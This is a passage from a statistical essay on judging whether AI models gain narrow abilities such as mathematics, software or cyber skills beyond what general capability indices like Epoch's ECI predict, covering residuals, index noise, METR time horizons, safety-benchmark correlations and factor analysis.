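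Five large residuals from one model family are also much weaker evidence than five from unrelated models. Alibaba presumably trained all the sizes on similar data, and whatever put one above the line probably put the others there too. The reference models are also grouped in families whose members tend to fall on the same side of the line. All three Falcon models fall below it, as do all four models in Meta's original LLaMA series. Ten of the 29 reference models are LLaMA or Llama 2 models or versions that others adapted from them. An analyst who treats the 29 as independent will therefore be too confident in the line.

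One remedy is to keep only one model from each family, though this shrinks the sample. Another is to leave out one developer at a time, fit the line to the rest, and see how well it predicts the results for the omitted developer's models. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) predicts METR's time horizon this way, but the available data are unevenly split among developers. Of its 24 models, 11 come from OpenAI, six from Anthropic, and two from Google.

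### When the index and the calendar rise together

The Qwen coding models are newer than the models in the fit, but a rough check suggests that this explains little of their lead of about 1. If every developer was training harder on school mathematics by late 2024, any new model would beat a line fitted to 2023 models. Epoch's table has GSM8K scores for six other 2024 models, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.1-8B. Their residuals average 0.17 and range from −0.41 to 0.70.

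The check works only because old and new models overlap in their index values. Record-setting models have almost no overlap, because each one scores higher than the one before. If a narrow ability has improved over time for reasons unrelated to general capability, the improvement will look like an effect of the index in a regression on record-setting models.

Adding the release date to the regression as a second predictor is the obvious response, but it makes the estimated effect of the index less certain. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found that release date accounted for about half the variation in the models' main dimension of capability in a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. With that much overlap, adding the date makes the estimate about 1.4 times as uncertain. If the date accounted for 95% of the variation, as it might among record-holders, the estimate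 would be 4.5 times as uncertain.

When release date is added to the regression, a residual compares a model with others of the same capability and age. Zhu points out that release date is a proxy for everything that comes with newer models, including better data and training methods, so adjusting for it also removes real progress. An evaluator who wants to know whether general capability predicts hacking skill may not want to remove that progress. The adjustment makes more sense for a buyer choosing between models released in the same month.

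### Errors in the index flatten the line

Regression treats the index as exact and assigns all the error to the narrow score. When the index values are noisy, the fitted line is too flat, because some models have high index values only by luck, and that luck doesn't raise their narrow scores. On average, the fitted slope equals the true slope multiplied by the share of the variation in index values that comes from real differences between models.

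In the invented example, if the reference models' true capabilities have a standard deviation of 3 points and their index values have errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, true differences account for 9 / (9 + 4), or 69%, of the variance in the index. The slope shrinks from 0.10 to 0.069, and the prediction for the model at 162 drops from 77% to 70%. The odds corresponding to its actual score of 90% are then 3.9 times the predicted odds instead of 2.7 times, only because of noise in the index. If the true capabilities had a standard deviation of 8 points, the slope would shrink by only 6%. Restricting the comparison to a few similar recent models, which seems prudent for other reasons, therefore makes this problem worse, because their capabilities vary less.

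The flattened line would still be the best predictor for another model from the same pool, because a high index value in that pool is partly luck. A new record-holder comes from outside that pool, and its index value is high mainly because models have improved overall. The flattened line will therefore tend to underpredict its score on the single ability, creating a false excess.

Analysts can correct for the error, but different corrections give different results. *The Price of Intelligence* regresses the prices of AI services on an estimated capability scale. Its main method fills in plausible capability values from the benchmark scores alone, which shrinks the slope to 0.61 times its value at the point estimate. The estimated annual fall in log prices ranges from 0.34 to 0.89 across three ways of treating the error and two sets of benchmarks for anchoring the scale. Although the fall in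 prices isn't a residual, it depends on the same slope, so a study of mathematics or hacking could produce a similar range of answers.

The line's position is also less certain farther from the reference models. In the invented example, the uncertainty of 0.15 at an index score of 162 is based on 20 reference models whose scores have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. At 174, the score Claude Fable 5.2 reached, the uncertainty would be 0.26. Both figures hold only if the line stays straight beyond the last reference model.

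### From the index to METR's time horizon

The best-known regression on a capability index predicts METR's time horizon. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* took the models for which METR had published horizons, chose about 60% of them at random, and fitted a line from estimated capability to the logarithm of the horizon. It then tested the line on the remaining 40%. The result was an R² of 0.85. (R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that the predictions account for. It can be negative on new data, if the predictions are worse than the plain average.)

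The study also tested whether a single benchmark would have done as well. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, gave an R² of 0.75. FrontierMath gave 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a horizon, and a high R² is easy to get with so few. Of the 38 benchmarks in the study, 20 shared fewer than five models with METR's data. The median R² among the other 18 was 0.62, and for SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, it was negative. This negative result is surprising because METR's tasks are also mostly about software. A benchmark's subject is evidently a poor guide to how well it predicts a related ability, at least when there are few models.

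The fitted formula is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

The paper measures capability on its own scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. That 0.84 difference corresponds to 20 points on the ECI, so one ECI point adds about 0.155 to the logarithm of the horizon. The horizon therefore doubles about every 4.5 points, close to the five points Epoch gave when it launched the index. For GPT-4, which scores 1.60, the formula gives a horizon of 3.8 minutes.

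*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of METR's method, gives METR's time horizon for GPT-4 as 4 minutes. It describes the horizon as a product of item response theory, with the difficulty of each of 228 software tasks predicted from the time a professional needs to complete it. The outcome in this regression is therefore itself an estimate from a statistical model. If an AI model's horizon looks too long for its index value, the AI model may be unusual, or the discrepancy may come from the curve METR fitted and the tasks it had.

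Newer data give a similar slope and show some of the scatter around it. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* lists horizons and ECI values, and a line fitted to ten recent models from its table can serve as a reference for an eleventh, Claude Opus 4.6. Along this line, the horizon doubles every 5.4 index points. The line predicts a horizon of 5.8 hours at Opus 4.6's ECI of 155.0, but the table lists 12.0 hours, about twice as long. Opus 4.6 therefore seems clearly better at long software tasks than its general capability implies.

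The newer Opus model's time horizon is 2.1 times what the line predicts from its index value, but this is within the 95% prediction interval of about 2 to 17 hours, so this evidence doesn't show that the horizon is unusually long. Much of the interval's width comes from a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose horizon of 39 minutes is about a third of what the line predicts. The newer model's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, was also above the line, at 4.9 hours against a predicted 3.0. The excess gain from one Opus model to the next is therefore a factor of 1.3, much less than 2.1.

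### Forecasts for models that outran the tests

The same regression can forecast a model's time horizon before METR has measured it. In 2026, Anthropic began to publish the AECI, its internal version of the ECI, which also includes results from the company's own benchmarks and so isn't directly comparable with the public scores. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post on a statistical consultant's blog, regressed the logarithm of METR's horizon on AECI values, which it read off a plot because Anthropic had published no numbers. R² was above 0.99 for the usual horizon, which is measured at a 50% success rate. The regression predicted that Claude Mythos Preview would have a horizon of 40.3 hours at a 50% success rate and 5.5 hours at an 80% success rate.

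Nobody could check the first forecast, because METR's longest task takes 30 hours and very few take more than 16. For the second, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, little more than half the prediction. However, according to *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, a follow-up on the same blog, METR had tested an early version of the model from February or March, while the AECI value belonged to the version that Anthropic launched in April. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a substantial gap between the two versions on some of its hacking tests. The apparent residual therefore compares one version's score with another version's index value, and is not evidence for or against the regression line.

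The follow-up also reports how the forecasts moved when the index changed. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of the earlier 25, and all the values on its plot moved slightly. After a new fit, the forecast for Mythos Preview at launch fell from 40.3 to 33.8 hours, and the forecast for Opus 4.7 fell from 18.8 to 15.4. An R² above 0.99 did not rule out these drops of 16% and 18%, because R² measures only how well the line fits the points used to fit it.

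Anthropic had at first set the wrong release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130. This mistake changed only the scale's zero and unit, so it didn't affect the regression's predictions. A regression can't compensate for a change in the benchmarks, however, because that shifts some models' scores more than others.

### Residuals that point to a developer

Epoch AI publishes curves of expected score against the ECI for GSM8K, the OTIS Mock AIME competition problems and the easier tiers of FrontierMath, with shaded 90% confidence bands. It takes the difficulties and slopes from the fit that produces the whole index, which at the time covered 147 models and 39 benchmarks, rather than from a separate regression for each benchmark. The curves make predictions easy to read off, but each benchmark helped set the index values, so residuals from its curve will be somewhat too small. If the bands are confidence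 intervals in the usual sense, they show uncertainty about the curve, and an ordinary model can fall well outside them.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares the joint fit's predictions with actual scores. The average R² was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. The paper calls this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind for tasks that involve images.

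"Weak" is a fair description, since the pattern was visible only after the fact and rests on two benchmarks out of 38. Still, if Anthropic's models have a standing lead in software, the fair comparison for a new Claude model is an earlier Claude model, because every release will show an "excess" when compared with the regression line alone.

### Do safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability?

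Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the largest early use of a general index to examine narrow benchmarks. In *Safetywashing*, they asked whether safety benchmarks, such as those for honesty, ethics and robustness, measured anything beyond how capable a model was. If the benchmarks didn't, a developer could train a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this practice safetywashing.

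They built their own index from 12 capability benchmarks, using the weighted sum of scores that varied most across models. For 26 chat models, this sum captured 71% of the variation in scores. They then calculated the rank correlation between the index and each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant safer. A rank correlation of 100% means the two measures put the models in exactly the same order, and −100% means the reverse order. For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

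| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotyped bias | 28.5% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
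| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lack of knowledge useful for attacks | −86.0% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The researchers found that about half the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, and that intuition was a poor guide to which ones did. Older robustness tests, which alter the wording of a question, followed capability closely. Resistance to deliberate attacks on a model's safeguards did not, although people make similar arguments for studying both.

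Whether a benchmark shows gains beyond general capability can depend on how it is scored. On the same set of questions, two common measures of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) had very different correlations with accuracy, 95.5% for the Brier score and only 20.1% for the root-mean-square calibration error. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, so a more capable model improves its Brier score even if its calibration stays the same. An analyst who finds no residual on a benchmark should therefore check whether the scoring rule can reveal one.

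The WMDP results are the most relevant to evaluators of dangerous abilities. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers, and a model that answers more questions correctly gets a worse safety score. The strongly negative correlations between safety scores and general capability mean that more capable models usually had more of this knowledge. This supports forecasting hazardous knowledge from an index, at least for the chat models of 2024, but answering questions about attacks doesn't show that a model can carry one out.

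A correlation is also less specific than a residual, because it describes a benchmark across all the models and doesn't predict any one model's score. If scores follow a straight line with a correlation of 0.86, individual models still scatter around that line with about half the standard deviation of the original scores (the square root of 1 − 0.86² is 0.51). A model can therefore score well above what its index value predicts.

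The correlation also depends on how widely the models vary in capability. Ren and colleagues included models from half a billion parameters up to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger. Under the same straight-line assumption, a correlation of 0.86 drops to about 0.64 in a group of models that varies only half as much in capability. A narrow ability that tracks the index across the full range of models may therefore follow it much less closely among the few leading models that evaluators worry about.

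They recommended that creators of safety benchmarks report each benchmark's correlation with capability, and that researchers look for properties that don't improve by default. They acknowledged that a low correlation alone doesn't make a benchmark good. A test that produced random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

### Predicting a benchmark from the others

Two years later, Zhu asked a similar question about benchmarks of economically valuable work. For each of four such benchmarks, Zhu tried to predict models' scores from their scores on the other 11 benchmarks on the leaderboard. The four included GDPval, which covers professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench, which covers work at a computer's command line. The sample was 96 model configurations, each consisting of one model at one setting, such as a given level of reasoning effort.

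A plain average of the other benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Release timing and scale alone accounted for 46%, so much of the relationship between an ability and a general index could reflect when models were released and their scale. Summarising the other benchmarks as three dimensions of capability, instead of one average, raised the figure from 77% to 81%. This modest improvement held up when Zhu removed near-duplicate settings of the same model, which cut the sample to 89. However, it appeared only with linear methods. Methods based on decision trees, which fitted these benchmarks less well, predicted better from the single average.

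Although the index explains 77% of the variation, its predictions still typically miss by almost half a standard deviation. A new model would have to beat its prediction by about a full standard deviation of the scores to stand out at the 95% level. The test was also easier for the index to pass because the average that predicted GDPval included the other three economic benchmarks. Zhu describes withholding all four at once as the sharper test, but the study didn't include it.

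## Separate indices for mathematics, software and cyber tasks

A regression on a single benchmark can't separate skill in a field from the quirks of that test. If a model scores higher than predicted on the OTIS competition problems, it may be good at mathematics generally, or its developer may have trained it on many similar problems. A domain index reduces this problem by using all of a model's benchmark results in a field. Epoch AI publishes three, for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and puts each on the scale of the general index so that readers can compare the numbers directly.

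### How Epoch computes a domain index

Epoch AI builds its mathematics and software indices from subsets of the benchmarks in its general index. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimates only the models' capabilities, using their scores in that one field. Each estimate minimizes the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values to help the fitting. A model needs scores on at least two benchmarks in the field.

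In an invented example, benchmark A has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.15, and benchmark B has a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.10. A model scores 90% on A and 60% on B. By the ECI formula, the score on A alone implies a capability of 164.6, and the score on B alone implies 169.1. The best joint fit is about 168.5, much nearer to B's figure. At that level, the expected score on A is near its maximum, so an extra point of capability raises it by only 0.8 percentage points, compared with 2.4 on B. The joint fit can therefore be several points away from A's figure without adding much squared error.

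Epoch AI then rescales the results to the same two anchors as the general index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It gives the example of a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155, whose mathematics scores are typical of a model with a general index of 160. The five-point gap is a residual for mathematics as a whole, in index points. On a mathematics benchmark with a slope of 0.10, this gap multiplies the odds of success by about 1.6.

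### The breakdown for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1

Lee's breakdown gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. Claude Fable 5.1 scores lower overall, at 164, but higher in software, at 167.

Epoch's pages give different general scores for Astra. One gives 166, Epoch's September 2026 page on the model gives 167, and by November the score had reached 169. The September mathematics score of 170 is therefore four points, three points or one point higher, depending on which general score is used. Only the four-point gap compares scores that Epoch published together.

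### A gain in mathematics also raises the yardstick

The general index includes the mathematics benchmarks, so a model that improves only in mathematics also gets a higher general score. The gap between the two indices therefore understates how much more mathematics has improved than other abilities.

The size of the effect depends on how much weight mathematics carries in the general index. Write w for that weight, and treat the general index as a weighted average:

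general = w × mathematics + (1 − w) × everything else

Rearranging gives

mathematics − everything else = (mathematics − general) / (1 − w)

If w is 30%, Astra's four-point gap becomes 4 / 0.7, or about 5.7 points, which puts everything other than mathematics at 164.3. At the same weight, if a model's mathematics index alone rose by ten points, its general index would rise by three and the published gap would grow by only seven.

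| Assumed weight of mathematics | Astra's lead in mathematics over everything else |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4 points |
| 20% | 5.0 points |
| 30% | 5.7 points |
| 40% | 6.7 points |
| 50% | 8.0 points |

The 30% is only an assumption, since the ECI has no fixed weights. A benchmark counts more when its curve is steep near the model's level and little when the model is close to the maximum score, so the weight of mathematics differs from model to model. It also changes as Epoch adds benchmarks. In July 2026, Bogaart and colleagues announced seven additions to the general index. If mathematics had made up 12 of the previous 41 benchmarks and none of the seven additions, its share by simple count would have fallen from 29% to 25%. Astra's gap would then have been slightly larger even though the model had not changed.

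The overlap can also make Astra look weak in software, where its index is two points below its general index. If mathematics and software each carry 30% of the weight, the remaining 40% must average 164.5 to produce a general index of 166. Astra's 164 in software is then practically level with those other fields, and the two-point gap comes mainly from mathematics raising the general index. For Fable 5.1, the overlap hides part of a lead in software, because at a weight of 30% its three-point surplus over the general index amounts to 4.3 points over everything else.

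Analysts can avoid the correction by comparing the mathematics index with an index that leaves mathematics out. Epoch's online tool lets users choose their own set of benchmarks, so this doesn't require refitting anything.

### Whether the gaps exceed the noise

In Epoch AI's table from before Astra's release, the general capability scores of leading models are uncertain by about three points in either direction. The scores of Astra and Fable 5.1 are probably about as uncertain.

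Domain indices should be less certain than the general index because they use fewer scores. If every benchmark carried the same amount of information and mathematics supplied 30% of the total, the 90% interval for the mathematics index would extend about 5.5 points either way (3 / √0.3), compared with 3 points for the general index. Astra's interval would then run from about 163 to 169 for the general index and from 164.5 to 175.5 for mathematics. If software also supplied 30%, the software intervals would run from about 158.5 to 169.5 for Astra and from 161.5 to 172.5 for Fable 5.1, whose general interval would run from about 161 to 167.

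The gap between the two indices is more certain than those ranges suggest. An unlucky mathematics score lowers both numbers, so part of the error cancels. Under the same assumptions, the variance of the gap is the variance of the mathematics index minus the variance of the general one, which gives an uncertainty of

√(5.5² − 3²) = 4.6 points

Astra's four-point gap is just inside that margin. Noise alone would produce a gap at least as large, in either direction, about 15% of the time. Astra's two-point deficit in software and Fable 5.1's three-point surplus are well inside the margin. These figures are rough because some of the published uncertainty comes from the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes, which affect many models alike, and because rounding means the four-point gap could be anything from three to five points.

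Fable 5.1's software surplus is more believable than its size alone suggests, because earlier models from the same developer show one too. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude models have scored above their general index in software in most generations. This pattern makes chance a less likely explanation, but it also means that the surplus may have carried over from earlier models, without Fable 5.1 improving more in software than in general capability.

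### The Cyber ECI

Because the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, Epoch adds 34 of them and refits the whole index. It then keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from this fit and re-estimates each model's capability from its cyber scores alone, as it does for mathematics and software.

Epoch still shows the general index beside the cyber index. Cyber tasks have almost no weight in the general index, so a large gain in cyber ability hardly raises it, and the gap between the two needs no correction for overlap. But the two scores now share little evidence, so their errors no longer cancel when one is subtracted from the other. If the general score is uncertain by three points and the cyber score by four, the gap is uncertain by five. The scores also come from separate fits, and the cyber fit can lag behind updates to the general index.

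Epoch AI published the first Cyber ECI results in June 2026, when it had collected about fifteen cyber benchmarks. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. The version Anthropic gave to selected companies in April was about seven months ahead of the Cyber ECI's straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. If the Cyber ECI rises about as fast as the general index, at 14 points a year, those leads equal roughly eight points for Mythos Preview and three or four for GPT-5.5.

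Both models were ahead of the trend even at the low end of their intervals. The evidence that Mythos Preview was further ahead is weaker because the intervals overlap, although the central estimates are far apart. Both figures compare cyber ability with its own past trend, so neither measures an excess gain over general capability. The Mythos Preview result can't easily be converted into such a measure because Epoch's table of general ECI values doesn't include the model. A model can have a Cyber ECI without the four scores that a general ECI requires.

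The index also helped settle a dispute over whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks. Some observers had argued that it was not. Epoch found that some of the tests behind this view had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and that many of the benchmarks were nearly saturated. Newer and harder tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, separated the models. ExploitBench asks a model to build attacks on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in web browsers. By September, OpenAI was reporting a score of 100% on it for GPT-6 Astra, so one of the index's best benchmarks for separating leading models in June was already saturated.

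Epoch expected only a modest improvement from Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos 5. On CyScenarioBench, where a model has to complete an attack from start to finish, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 16.6% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and Mythos 5 in 36.7%. Mythos Preview's odds of success were 2.1 times those of Opus 4.8, and Mythos 5's were 1.4 times those of Mythos Preview.

In June, the Cyber ECI covered less than its name suggests. Most of its benchmarks tested whether a model could exploit a flaw, and only one was explicitly about defence. No unsaturated benchmark measured how well models find flaws in source code, so Epoch used other evidence to assess that half of Anthropic's claim. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier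 models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that the advance in exploiting flaws was clear but the advance in finding them was uncertain.

Epoch also made judgement calls in handling the scores. Its staff suspected that many of the 898 flaws in ExploitGym did not allow a full attack, and the benchmark's makers estimated in private correspondence that 60% to 70% of them did. Epoch therefore treated 65% as full marks. A model that exploited 292 of the flaws would score 50% under this rule instead of 33%, which doubles its odds of success. Epoch reports that its results were much the same with any ceiling of 50% or more, which is reassuring about this choice. Among its other choices, Epoch counts each of the four difficulty tiers in the UK AI Security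 Institute's hacking challenges as a separate benchmark, which gives that style of test more influence.

### Compared with a regression on one benchmark

A domain index is less noisy than a single-benchmark regression. In the invented regression example, ordinary models missed the line by 0.35 in log-odds, which is 3.5 index points at a slope of 0.10. If four benchmarks each had misses of that size and the misses were independent, their average would be off by about 1.75 points. Strength in mathematics would not average out, because it raises all four scores. Domain indices also allow comparisons between models that took different tests in a field, and they express leads in different fields in the same unit. A four-point lead in mathematics or software means that a model performs in that field like one four points higher on the general scale.

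With very few benchmarks, much of this advantage disappears, and the published interval can be misleading. To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch draws a plausible set of difficulties and slopes from the general fit, resamples the model's scores in the field with replacement, and refits its capability. It usually does this 10,000 times and reports the range of the middle 90% of results. For a model with only two scores, a quarter of the resamples contain the first score twice and a quarter contain the second score twice. In the example with benchmarks A and B, resampling alone would give an interval from 164.6 to 169.1, whose ends are the estimates from each benchmark alone. If the two benchmarks had agreed, resampling would have added no width, even though two agreeing results do not prove that the estimate is precise.

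Whoever builds an index must also decide which benchmarks belong to the field, even though many tasks draw on several abilities. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* gives the example of SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark that mainly reflects a model's ability to carry out programming jobs but is also somewhat sensitive to mathematical ability. A gain in mathematics alone could therefore raise the software index a little and look less specific than it was.

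Other index makers group abilities differently. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives factual knowledge of engineering only 30% of the weight in its Engineering Index. Science and quantitative reasoning carry 20% each, and programming and office-style knowledge work carry 15% each. A model could therefore score higher on this index without learning anything new about engineering. But the fixed weights let anyone calculate exactly how much each part contributed to a rise, which is an advantage over Epoch's approach.

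The most serious loss comes from forcing every field onto the general scale, which hides differences in how fast fields improve. If mathematics had always improved twice as fast as everything else, the progress from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 would still count as 20 points on the mathematics index, because Epoch fixes both models' scores on it, and later gains would shrink in proportion. Epoch therefore warns against using domain indices to compare the long-run pace of different fields.

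The anchors can also distort a single model's gap. Claude models have tended to be weak in mathematics for their general level, and one of the two anchors is a Claude model. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mathematics scores corresponded to 127 and GPT-5's to 150, rescaling would compress those 23 points into 20, and a model whose mathematics scores corresponded to 173 would appear at 170. If Astra were that model, rescaling would have reduced its gap from seven points to four. An anchor with unusually strong mathematics could shift the result in the other direction, depending on which anchor it was.

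The method can still detect a sudden jump in one field, or a change in the profile of one developer's models. Early Claude models had mathematics indices clearly below their general ones, but those of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point. Epoch AI says the gap may be narrowing. If so, the newer models' excess gain in mathematics only brought their mathematics indices level with their general ones.

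## Statistical studies of how much one general factor explains

Separate indices for mathematics and software make sense only if models' relative strengths in the two fields differ by more than noise. If scores depended only on a single underlying ability and luck, a model could still beat its prediction on a mathematics benchmark, but the excess would be luck, and its score on a fresh set of similar problems would return to the prediction. The larger the share of variation in scores that one factor explains, the less room there is for gains specific to a field. Researchers measure that share in two closely related ways.

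### Components and factors

Both methods start from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. In principal component analysis, the first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models. The second is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Analysts usually rescale the benchmarks to have equal variance and report each component's share of the total variance.

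Factor analysis instead treats each score as the result of a hidden cause plus a remainder:

score = loading × general factor + remainder specific to the benchmark

If the scores and the factor are rescaled to a variance of 1, the squared loading is the share of the benchmark's variance that the factor explains. When there are several factors, each has its own squared loading. Kearns (2025), in the Oxford thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that principal component analysis has no remainder term. Quirks of a single benchmark, such as confusing instructions, therefore end up in the components, whereas factor analysis can separate them out. Psychologists developed factor analysis for human tests, but *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) stresses that applying it to language models rests on a mathematical analogy and implies nothing about how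 the models think.

The first component's share is closely tied to the average correlation between benchmarks. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the share is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If four benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.9, the first principal component explains 3.7 / 4, or about 92%, of the variance. It would still explain 25% if the four were uncorrelated, so the share is hard to interpret without knowing the number of benchmarks.

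Even when a general factor explains a large share of a benchmark's variance, gains specific to that benchmark can be sizeable. If the factor explains three-quarters of the variance, the residuals have half the standard deviation of the scores. For example, if models' log-odds of success on the benchmark have a standard deviation of 1.5, the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.75, and a residual of that size multiplies or divides the odds of success by 2.1.

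Some of the variation that a general factor leaves unexplained is noise, but not necessarily most of it. *CogBattery* (2026) gave language models a battery of cognitive tests and found that their scores on working-memory tests correlated at only 0.08, compared with 0.32 in humans. The tests had reliabilities of at least 0.97 for the models (1 would mean no noise), so noise can't explain the weak correlation.

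A first component that explains most of the variance also doesn't rule out a real jump by a single model. Suppose a table covers 100 models and 12 benchmarks, and one model scores three standard deviations above its prediction on one benchmark. That result would be remarkable, but it would account for less than 1% of the variance in the table (3² / 100 / 12).

### The component that looked like Claude

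Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the scores behind the ECI, which combined 39 benchmarks at the time. The author kept only benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, used each model's best result across reasoning settings, and converted the scores to log-odds. The author filled in missing scores using those of the five most similar models, giving closer matches more weight.

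The first component explained about half the variance. All its weights were positive, and the 12 largest were fairly even, ranging from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4. A model that scores well on this component therefore tends to do well in science, programming and mathematics.

The second component gave positive weights to tests in which a model does tasks on a computer, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). It gave negative weights to vision tests, such as VideoMME (−0.35), and to FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26). This combination puzzled the author until a colleague recognised it as characteristic of Claude models. The five models with the highest values on the component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

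The statistical evidence for this "Claudiness" is borderline. Parallel analysis, a standard check, compares each component with those from random tables of the same shape. The second component was barely larger than chance would produce, and the later ones were consistent with noise. The author's method of filling in missing scores may also have strengthened the pattern. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, its missing scores are copied from theirs, so their similarity is counted more than once. The pattern does fit the domain indices, on which Claude models have tended to be stronger in software than in mathematics, but the two analyses share much of their data.

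Only one of the seven benchmarks that dominate the second component is also among the 12 that dominate the first, general component. The general component may therefore be a weaker guide to vision and computer use than to science or mathematics.

### How closely benchmarks agree

In a separate study, Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks with at least five models in common. The median correlation across 17 benchmarks was 0.73. (The number of benchmarks is given as 15 elsewhere in the write-up and in Epoch AI's newsletter.) Epoch also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The median correlation between a benchmark and the ECI was 0.90, and the lowest was 0.46.

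These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the field matters. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes a bifactor model, in which a general factor affects every result and a second factor affects only the results within one group. The groups in that paper are benchmarks, but they could also be fields. In that case, two benchmarks from different fields share only the general factor, so their correlation of 0.68 is the general factor's share of the variance. Two from the same field also share the field factor, which must account for the extra 0.11 in their correlation. The remaining 0.21 of the variance is specific to the individual benchmark or is noise.

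Taking square roots gives standard deviations of 0.82 for general capability and 0.33 for strength in a field, so models differ about two and a half times as much in general capability as in strength in a field. The estimate is crude because it combines medians of rank correlations. The bifactor model also assumes that the factors are uncorrelated, which *AI Cartography* considers unlikely for real capabilities.

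Epoch AI warns that samples spanning several years inflate the correlations, because later models are better at almost everything. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and those two would rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, and their rankings could easily differ from one benchmark to another.

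In the same breakdown, if the standard deviation of general capability were half as large, the general variance would fall from 0.68 to 0.17, while the field's 0.11 and the benchmark's 0.21 would stay the same. The general factor would then explain 35% of the total variance instead of 68%, and the field would explain 22% instead of 11%. Correlations would fall to 0.35 across fields and 0.57 within them. This year's leading models have a similarly narrow spread in general capability, so comparisons among them are roughly like this case.

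### Whether the general factor has weakened

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, examined how the correlations have changed over time. On five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance among 19 models, compared with the 40–60% typical of human intelligence tests. Krakauer then divided a larger set of models into periods and repeated the analysis with the benchmarks MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval (programming).

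| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that the general factor was strongest while developers were mainly building larger models, and that it split when reasoning models arrived. A second factor then seemed to separate tasks that depend on a long search for a solution, such as MATH, from tasks that depend on broad recall, such as MMLU.

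The last row is weak evidence, as Krakauer acknowledges, because it contains only four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so even if their scores on four benchmarks were purely random, the first component would explain between half and two-thirds of the variance on average. The 64% in the last row falls within that range. Saturation may also have lowered the figure, since it weakens a benchmark's correlations with the others even if the models' abilities are as closely linked as before.

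### Indices with more than one dimension

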